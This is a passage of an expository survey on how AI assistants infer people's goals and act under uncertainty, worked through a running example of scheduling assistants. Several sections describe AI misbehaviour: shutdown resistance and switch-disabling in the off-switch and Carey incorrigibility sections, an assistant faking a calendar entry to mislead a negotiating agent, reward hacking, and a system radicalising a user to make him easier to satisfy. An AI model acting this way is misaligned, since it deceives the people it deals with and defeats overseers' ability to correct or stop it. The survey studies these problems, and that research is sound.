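To find P(actions | goal), the observer needs a model of how the other agent chooses. Baker and colleagues assume that it is noisily rational, meaning that it usually picks the best action but sometimes a worse one:

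P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, so its actions give no evidence about its goal. If β is large, it almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose Ana has to schedule several two-hour workshops, each of which can start at 11:00 or 15:00. Her assistant considers two possible goals. If she wants to finish early, 11:00 is worth 2 to her and 15:00 is worth 0. If she wants to keep lunch free, 11:00 is worth −3, because the workshop would run until 13:00, and 15:00 is worth 1. With β = 0.5, the chance that she books 11:00 is

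- *e*<sup>1</sup> / (*e*<sup>1</sup> + *e*<sup>0</sup>) ≈ 0.73 if she wants to finish early
- *e*<sup>−1.5</sup> / (*e*<sup>−1.5</sup> + *e*<sup>0.5</sup>) ≈ 0.12 if she wants to keep lunch free

If the assistant starts by treating the two goals as equally likely, one booking at 11:00 raises the probability of "finish early" to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) ≈ 0.86. A second raises it to about 0.97. The assistant can also predict Ana's next choice by averaging over the two goals, weighted by their probabilities. The chance it gives 11:00 rises from 43% before any bookings to 72% after two.

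These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. With β = 2, a single booking would raise the probability of "finish early" above 99.9%, so an assistant that overestimates how consistently Ana chooses will be sure of her goal too soon. With the original β but a starting probability of only 10% for "finish early", the first booking would raise that probability to 41%. The formula also compares only the goals on the list. If Ana booked 11:00 because the trainer had no other time, the assistant would still conclude that she probably wants to finish early.

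### When the goal may have changed

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and started the next. They built a model for each explanation. The first assumes a fixed goal and treats every detour as noise, the second lets the goal change after any action, and the third allows subgoals along the way. They also included a simple rule that an agent's goal is whatever it last moved towards.

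In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The model that allowed a dot's goal to change matched these ratings best. The participants also considered what the dot could have done. When a dot moved around a wall that had a gap in it, they thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to.

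An observer that allows for changes in another agent's goal gives less weight to old evidence. Suppose Ana books her third workshop for 15:00. If her assistant assumes that her goal is fixed, the probability it assigns to "finish early" falls from 0.97 to 0.92. If it assumes a 10% chance that she switches goals between bookings, the probability falls from 0.96 to 0.66. The second assistant would notice a real change sooner, but a single unusual booking would also mislead it more.

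### Recognising a plan by comparing costs

In a long task an agent can act in far too many ways for an observer to list them all. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoid this by using an ordinary planning program. For each candidate goal *G*, the program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If these cost *c*(*G*, *O*) and *c*(*G*, not *O*), then

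P(*O* | *G*) / P(not *O* | *G*) = exp(−β × [*c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*, not *O*)])

A goal predicts the observed actions well if an agent with that goal could have avoided them only by acting much less efficiently. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid takes a step up, and its three possible goals are up and to the left, straight up, and up and to the right. The step is on a shortest route to all three. However, an agent heading for the left or right goal could have started with a sideways step without lengthening its route, while an agent heading straight up would have needed two extra steps. The step therefore favours the goal straight up. With β = 1 and equal priors, that goal has a probability of 0.47 and each of the others has 0.27.

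Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted a perfectly efficient plan for reaching it. In one example, an agent wanders a little on its way to one of six goals. The earlier method would have ruled out all six, but the new method ranks them and identifies the right one after 11 steps.

The quality of the planning program affects how accurately an observer infers a goal. In one test, the observer saw half of an agent's actions and had to work out which of 20 words the agent was spelling with blocks. With a program that finds the best possible plans, the true word was always among those rated most likely, but each problem took an average of about 24 minutes. A program that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds but succeeded only 54% of the time. In the other five sets of problems, the fast program succeeded at least 80% of the time with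 half of the actions visible.

The method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the agent and the observer both know the starting situation. Ana's assistant doesn't know what is in Ben's private calendar, so if his assistant turns down 11:00 because of a dental appointment, hers may mistake this for a preference for late meetings.

### Combining words with actions

People also give instructions, which are often ambiguous on their own. Suppose Ana has calls at 11:00 and 15:00 and writes, "Can you move that call?" If she has just reserved a room for 11:00, she probably means the 11:00 call.

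Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that makes such inferences. It assumes that the person has a plan for both parties, carries out their own part and mentions some of the rest. In simplified form, it calculates

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

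A language model supplies the last term by estimating how likely someone with that plan would be to use those words.

CLIPS updates only on the person's actions and words, not on the assistant's own behaviour. Otherwise, an assistant that has done nothing so far may wrongly conclude that the person's plan never needed its help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person has to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household tasks. In one household task, the person puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that the person wants three of each. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal.

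| Method | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (words and actions) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

No method could score 1, since some problems leave the goal ambiguous even with all the evidence. Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so actions alone revealed very little. The researchers designed many of the problems so that words or actions alone would be ambiguous, and combining them would help less if people gave clearer instructions. CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is feasible only when there are few. It also assumes that the speaker is cooperating, which is reasonable for Ana but less so for Ben's assistant during a negotiation.

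### Working out who is doing what

Members of a team have to infer one another's current tasks as well as their goals. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies this in simulated kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*, where agents chop ingredients, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. They all want the same dish and can see the whole kitchen, but can't communicate.

Their method, Bayesian Delegation, estimates the whole allocation of tasks at once. With two agents and two tasks there are four allocations: each agent takes a different task (in two ways), or both work on the same one (also in two ways). Each agent calculates

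P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × P(actions so far | allocation)

The prior excludes tasks that nobody can start yet and favours tasks that the agents can finish quickly. The second factor uses the noisily rational model again, this time to score each agent's actions by how well they advance its supposed task. An agent then takes the most likely allocation and plans its own part. It includes itself in the calculation but uses only what everybody could see, so its private intention doesn't count. This helps the agents converge on the same allocation.

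Wang and colleagues compared this method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table shows the average number of steps the agents took, with a limit of 100.

| Method | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, but never updates it | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updates, but starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
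| Never assigns two agents to one task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignores what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, most of the benefit came from a sensible prior, and watching the other agent saved only about two steps, compared with about seven when there were three agents. Updating on what the other agent did mattered most when the recipe's steps could be done in several orders and neither agent could finish alone. Agents that didn't update sometimes got stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put theirs down.

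The researchers also paired each kind of agent with the other kinds. Bayesian Delegation had the best average (48.3 steps), but the version with equal priors averaged 48.8, and the difference may be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 45 people watched pairs of agents and judged what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgments better than the other methods did.

Ana's and Ben's assistants could use the same approach to decide which of them books a room, which the theory of group intentions left undecided. If Ben's assistant sees that Ana's has started to compare rooms, it can leave the booking to her assistant. But Wang and colleagues gave their agents the list of tasks and a full view of one another, and office software seldom provides either. The agents in their study also couldn't tell when they had finished their own part of a shared task.

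Sometimes an agent's goal is about another agent. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to cases where an observer has to decide whether one agent is helping or hindering another, such as one trying to climb a hill. Ana's assistant has a similar problem when Ben's assistant keeps asking for more details, since Ben's may be trying to find a good slot or to use up the morning.

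### How well do language models infer goals?

A language model can estimate a goal without any of these formulas. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a formal description of a simulated world, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions. The four worlds involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and handling containers with dock robots. The lists contained about 14 goals on average.

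For comparison, they used a conventional program based on landmarks, which are actions an agent must take at some point to achieve a given goal. The program rates each goal by the share of that goal's landmarks it has seen the agent take. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those rated most likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Share of actions shown | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
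|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and failed to use the new evidence. GPT-5.4 improved only when given most of the actions. Qwen often returned no answer.

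GPT-OSS did best among the models. Its lead over the landmark program with 10% of the actions visible is misleading, because it named an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely, while the program named 1.3. Precision, which gives less credit for longer lists, was 27.6% for GPT-OSS and 39.4% for the program. When both saw every action, GPT-OSS had the higher precision (94.2% against 89.1%).

GPT-OSS, a small open model, surprisingly beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The prompt asked for the scores before an explanation, so reasoning could only help a model if it came before the answer. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200, so the result may largely reflect how much each model reasoned. Length alone wasn't enough, however, because Qwen produced even more. The prompt also didn't mention that some actions might be missing, and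 several models mistook the gaps for impossible sequences. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with time to reason and a clearer prompt.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The methods above mostly choose from a list of possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to reconstruct a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed it as a way to teach machines a skill from examples and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The same paper identified the main difficulty, that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, one of these gives 0 for everything, which makes every action equally good.

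Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If Ana's rewards all double, she still ranks the slots in the same order.

Other differences matter more. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour can't distinguish a reward function *r* from

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γ E[Φ(*s*′)]

where *s* is the current situation, *a* the action, *s*′ the next situation and γ the discount on future rewards. More data from the same environment doesn't help. Suppose one reward function gives Ben's assistant 3 points for a meeting. Another gives it 1 point for sending an invitation and 2 for the meeting, and takes 1 away if the invitation lapses. Ignoring discounting, every completed attempt earns the same total under both. But if Ben's company adopts a calendar in which invitations never lapse,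 the second function rewards sending invitations that nobody will answer. An observer who had seen only the old calendar couldn't have predicted which assistant would start doing this.

One response is to use a further principle to choose a single reward function. Ng and Russell prefer the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field's algorithms as different principles for making this choice. Such a principle gives a definite answer, but not necessarily the right one.

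Observing an agent in different environments reveals more about its goal if the environments differ in the right ways. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in a different layout. A reward function learned in the first grid also worked in the second, but learning in the second left ambiguities that could cause failures in the first.

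Some tasks don't require the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This is enough for an assistant that takes over Ana's scheduling under the same conditions, but not if she moves to a job with different hours.

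*IR³* (2026) applies the method to language models to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. It can recover how much more one answer is worth than another to the same prompt, but it can't compare answers to different prompts.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed agent chooses well, or at least noisily well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without this assumption. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If Ana always books 11:00, at least three pairs fit:

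- She likes 11:00 and chooses well.
- She dislikes 11:00 and always chooses the worst option.
- She wants nothing and books 11:00 out of habit.

Different combinations of a goal and a planner (the method an agent uses to turn its goal into actions) can explain the same behaviour. More observation can't separate combinations that predict the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

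Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. The habit explanation is also short, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of a real person also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, affect how much people will pay for goods.

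The last part of the argument is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones, mainly on the grounds that human biases are complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and a long account of someone's goals and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the odd pairs would be nearly as short, and small differences in length depend on the programming language, so it would be risky to rely on them to decide whether Ana likes or dislikes 11:00.

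Armstrong and Mindermann reply that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonably rational. People routinely agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The noisily rational model is one such assumption, and it rules out the possibility that Ana always chooses the worst option. The model fails when people's errors are systematic. If the booking form suggests 11:00 and Ana rarely changes it, her assistant will mistake the default for a strong preference. Some researchers therefore infer particular biases and preferences together. The assistant could also ask Ana, but it would have to interpret her answer, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

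### Agents that know they are being watched

An agent that knows it is being observed may choose its actions partly for their effect on the observer, which can make its goal easier to infer. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström describe a robot that models its human teammate as a goal recogniser and chooses the plan that best distinguishes its goal from the alternatives. Ana's assistant might likewise start by putting a room in the shared calendar, to show Ben's assistant that it is handling the booking.

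An agent could use the same kind of calculation to mislead. Suppose Ana wants to keep lunch free, and Ben's assistant can see her calendar and reasons with the numbers from the workshop example. If Ana's assistant enters a fake workshop at 11:00, Ben's assistant raises its probability for "finish early" to 0.86. Ana's assistant can then present 15:00, which suits her anyway, as a concession and ask for something in return. This resembles lying about a goal in a negotiation, but nobody has to make a false statement to Ben.

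Ben's assistant can guard against bluffs by including them in its model. If it thinks that Ana would bluff half the time when she wants lunch free, the probability of an 11:00 booking under that goal rises from 0.12 to 0.56. One booking then raises the probability of "finish early" only from 0.50 to 0.57. It is hard to estimate how often she bluffs, since her assistant may anticipate the suspicion and adjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such reasoning about each other's reasoning can quickly become intractable. CLIPS limits it by assuming that both sides are working towards the same goal, but opponents can't make that assumption.

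An observer is safer relying on actions that would be hard to fake. Ana has to miss lunch to attend a real workshop at 11:00, while her assistant can delete a fake one in a second. An observer can also test the other agent. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) points out that standard methods assume a passive observer, and it combines recognition with planning so that the observer can act to learn more. For example, Ben's assistant could offer 11:00 unconditionally. If Ana's assistant had been bluffing, it would have to accept a slot she dislikes or find an excuse. But Ben prefers to meet late, so if her assistant accepts, he gets a worse slot in exchange for the information.

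## How should an agent act when its objective is uncertain or changing?

After seeing Ana book one workshop at 11:00, her assistant estimates an 86% chance that she wants to finish early and a 14% chance that she wants to keep lunch free. When it schedules her next workshop, it could act on the more likely goal or ask her first. The better choice depends on both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be.

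### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such problems as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has these main parts:

- a set of situations, and a rule for how the two players' actions change them
- a parameter θ that describes what the person wants, which only the person knows
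- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ) for each step, which depends on the situation and both actions and which both players receive
- a prior over θ and the starting situation, which both players know

The robot's terminal goal is always to get the person what she wants, and only its estimate of θ changes. If it learns that its owner wants coffee every morning, it should make her coffee, not want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot and the person can do as well as possible together even if the robot considers only the current situation and its current beliefs about θ.

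Because the players share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, the robot concludes that she prefers them and makes 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she likes them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each reduces the value of her own items by 0.04 but increases the value of the robot's by 3.2.

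A person teaching a robot may act differently from one working alone, and most methods of goal inference don't account for this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the teacher's best action generally depends on the robot's current beliefs, so she also needs some idea of what they are.

### When is it worth asking?

In the workshop example, 11:00 is worth 2 to Ana if she wants to finish early and −3 if she wants to keep lunch free. For 15:00 the values are 0 and 1. Let *p* be the chance that she wants to finish early, and suppose that interrupting her with a question costs 0.5. If she answers correctly, the assistant can then book the right slot. Its three options are worth

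- booking 11:00: 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3
- booking 15:00: 1 − *p*
- asking first: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) − 0.5 = *p* + 0.5

| What the assistant has seen | *p* | Book 11:00 | Book 15:00 | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | **1.00** |
| One booking at 11:00 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 0.14 | **1.36** |
| Two bookings at 11:00 | 0.97 | **1.85** | 0.03 | 1.47 |
| One booking at 15:00 | 0.23 | −1.85 | **0.77** | 0.73 |

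Asking is better than booking 11:00 as long as *p* is below 0.875, so the assistant asks after one booking at 11:00 and acts after two. It would act without asking after a single booking at 15:00, because wrongly booking 15:00 leaves Ana only 2 points worse off than the right slot would, while wrongly booking 11:00 leaves her 4 points worse off.

The value of a question also depends on how often the assistant can use the answer. If Ana has six more workshops to schedule and her goal stays the same, one answer covers them all. Asking is then better than booking all six at 11:00 as long as *p* is below about 0.98, so the assistant should still ask after two bookings.

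The language-model agents that rarely asked about incomplete instructions behaved as if they would be heavily penalized for asking or were already sure of the goal. A designer can discourage this by setting a reasonable penalty for questions, but only if the agent also estimates its uncertainty realistically.

### Leaving the off switch alone

A person may also want to stop an agent that hasn't asked. An agent with a fixed goal has an instrumental reason to prevent this, since it usually can't achieve its goal once switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

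Their robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, who knows *U* while the robot doesn't. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it continue or switch it off. A rational person allows the action only when *U* is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This gives the main result:

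E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice without her. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be less than the average of *U* or less than 0. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better because the person's decision gives it useful information, as an answer to a question would.

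Suppose Ana's assistant proposes to book 11:00, and not booking is worth 0. If *p* is 0.86, booking immediately is worth 1.30 and letting her veto the booking is worth 0.86 × 2 = 1.72. If *p* is 0.97, the values are 1.85 and 1.94. The benefit of allowing a veto falls from 0.42 to 0.09, and it disappears when the assistant is certain.

The result assumes that waiting itself doesn't reduce the payoff, that the robot cares only about the person's benefit, that its beliefs about *U* are sound, and that the person makes the right decision. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If Ana makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth 1.51 when *p* is 0.86, still more than acting. When *p* is 0.97, waiting is worth only 1.74, and the assistant does better by bypassing her.

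Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out this trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how steeply this chance rises with *U*. A correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's decisions track *U*. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person's corrections were random, like a power cut.

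A designer could strengthen a robot's incentive to let a person switch it off by making the robot less certain about what the person wants than the evidence justifies. But the robot would then be less useful, and in simulations from "The Off-Switch Game" the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. "The Off-Switch Game" also notes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants in its model. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

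### What if the agent's model is wrong?

One objection is that the agent stops deferring once it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that a person may know facts that the robot lacks, even when the robot knows exactly what she wants. Ana might know that the trainer is ill, for instance. If the assistant accounts for such gaps in its knowledge, it has a reason to wait for her. An assistant that knew everything relevant would do what she wanted anyway, so the danger is an agent that is certain but wrong.

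*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples of this. In the simplest one, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which it is and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. A faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it values both possible outcomes at more than 1.

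The 5% chance of disaster lowers the expected total by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so the total is negative whatever the person advises. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. A faulty robot infers from the order to stop that the outcome is the one it values at 54, which gives it no reason to stop.

The same could happen to Ana. If a bug changes the −3 for a lost lunch to 3, her assistant will rate 11:00 as good under both goals. When she objects, it will correctly infer that she wants lunch free and book 11:00 anyway. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* are sound.

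Carey then tries several fixes. If the programmer hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can achieve an expected total of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down when it should be doing its job. Giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing can remove its reason to resist, but only if avoiding the switch would reduce its reward. If it can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, for instance by reusing the switch's parts, it will.

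Another idea is a trial period in which the robot follows orders and checks whether it can predict them. If its predictions are poor, it keeps deferring. This would catch many errors, but Carey describes one it would miss, in which the robot mistakes two different actions for one. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly and then carries out the worse action every time.

Sign errors are only one kind of mistake. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that even mildly wrong assumptions about how people choose can prevent an agent from accurately inferring what they want. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic problem that a person's values may be impossible to compare on one scale. An agent may therefore be unsure whether Ana has a utility function at all, not just which one she has. This matters less for a workshop,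 where she has to pick a slot anyway, than for a choice between her career and her family.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could exist within the framework of assistance games but doesn't provide one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use a limited supply of human oversight, in a model that doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences. Uncertainty seems a good reason for an assistant to ask questions but a poor sole reason to obey an order to stop, because such orders matter most when the assistant's model has failed.

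### Helping to build an unknown house

Assistance games were long too hard to solve except in very small examples, because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with performance guarantees for repeated interactions.

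Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger game in *AssistanceZero*. It is based on Minecraft, and a person and an assistant build a house from blocks, but only the person sees the plan. There are over 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

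The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might obstruct the person in order to place the blocks itself. The best version built only 7% of the house.

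Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. One neural network predicts both the finished house and the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to compare possible moves. In the same test, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. Simulated builders that only maximised reward were far too efficient, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes when real people finished 42%. Builders that only imitated recorded players were too slow, finishing 17%. Builders that combined imitation with planning finished 44%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising builders performed worst, a practical example of the harm a wrong model of people can do.

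The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like ordinary language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, and the other also learned to imitate a human expert. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Person's building actions | Share the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
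| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

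The comparison probably overstates AssistanceZero's advantage somewhat. The imitating assistant learned from only a few recorded sessions with an expert, and the researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, because it is hard to apply to this game. AssistanceZero also had a correct scoring rule and learned from houses similar to those in the test, so the experiment doesn't address Carey's objection. It does show that an assistant can act well despite enormous uncertainty about the goal.

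Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would start without knowing the task, so it would have a reason to ask questions. Misleading the user would help the assistant only if it also misled the judge.

### Serving several people

An assistant with several principals has to learn what each one wants and decide how to combine their wishes. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that books the meeting slot with the highest total value. With the values from the bargaining example (10, 6 and 2 for Ana, and 1, 5 and 8 for Ben), 11:00 and 13:00 tie for the highest total, at 11. If Ben exaggerates and says 15:00 is worth 12 to him, its total rises from 10 to 14 and the assistant books it, giving him his favourite slot.

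The assistant could instead maximise the value for whoever does worse. That rule selects 13:00, where the lower value is 5. But if Ben falsely claims that 13:00 is worth only 1 to him, the rule selects 15:00. Similar lies can also change which time the Nash product selects, as shown earlier.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) explain why a cleverer rule won't stop people from misleading an assistant that serves several of them. They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which says roughly that people can manipulate any procedure for making a group choice unless one person decides, only two outcomes are possible, or the procedure is a lottery between procedures of these kinds. A single principal has no reason to mislead the assistant because they share the same goal.

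An assistant that watches people instead of asking them faces the same problem, as the example of the fake workshop showed. Fickinger and colleagues show that for a common family of learning methods, a person can quickly calculate the most effective misleading behaviour. They also cite Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its users' messages. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks.

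Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people taking them. Suppose each person wants to maximise

β × (value of their own actions) + (value of what the robot then does)

A person loses nothing by misleading the robot when β is 0, but when β is large, acting against their own preferences loses them more than the robot could give back. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when all values are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, honesty is always best if β is greater than *M*. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote among three people on three options, with ties broken at random, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

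This works only while people do much of the work themselves. As a shared assistant takes over more of Ben's schedule, his own bookings matter less to him compared with the assistant's choices, so he has less reason to be honest. Even with honest information, the assistant would still have to choose between maximising the total value and maximising the lower value.

### When the agent can change what people want

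Standard assistance games treat a person's preferences, θ, as fixed, but people change their minds, sometimes because of the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which instruction to follow. If it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it might also have learned to soothe her worries about her health so that she would be happy with the fast food.

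The dynamic-reward Markov decision process lets θ, the person's state of mind, change over time. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can affect which state comes next. Each reward function can also be used to evaluate what happens when the person is in another state of mind, so somebody has to decide which one to use.

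In their main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or lets him return to normal. Carroll and colleagues give these values for each step:

| Who evaluates the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

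Suppose the system runs for three steps and Bob starts out normal. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he is normal when the first step begins and a conspiracy theorist from then on. The totals depend on whose preferences count:

| Whose preferences count | Never show them | Always show them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's before the influence | 30 | −300 | never |
| Bob's at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | always |
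| Bob's after the influence | 30 | 300 | always |

Judging each step by the preferences he has at that step gives the system a reason to change him, even though it seems reasonable because he is the one living through that moment. The system accepts one bad step so that the user is easily satisfied at every later one. With only two steps, it would leave him alone, because the total would be 20 if it did and 0 if it changed him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for irreversible changes between two states of mind. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

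But shorter planning doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. A system that plans only one step ahead may show a user clickbait to get an immediate click, while one that plans further ahead would account for the trust users lose in its recommendations. And if outcomes are judged by Bob's final preferences, influencing him is best even when planning only one step ahead (100 against 10).

Following Bob's original preferences gives the intuitively right answer here, but not always. If the system first met him as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him that way, even if he later started to have doubts. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him even after he regrets it.

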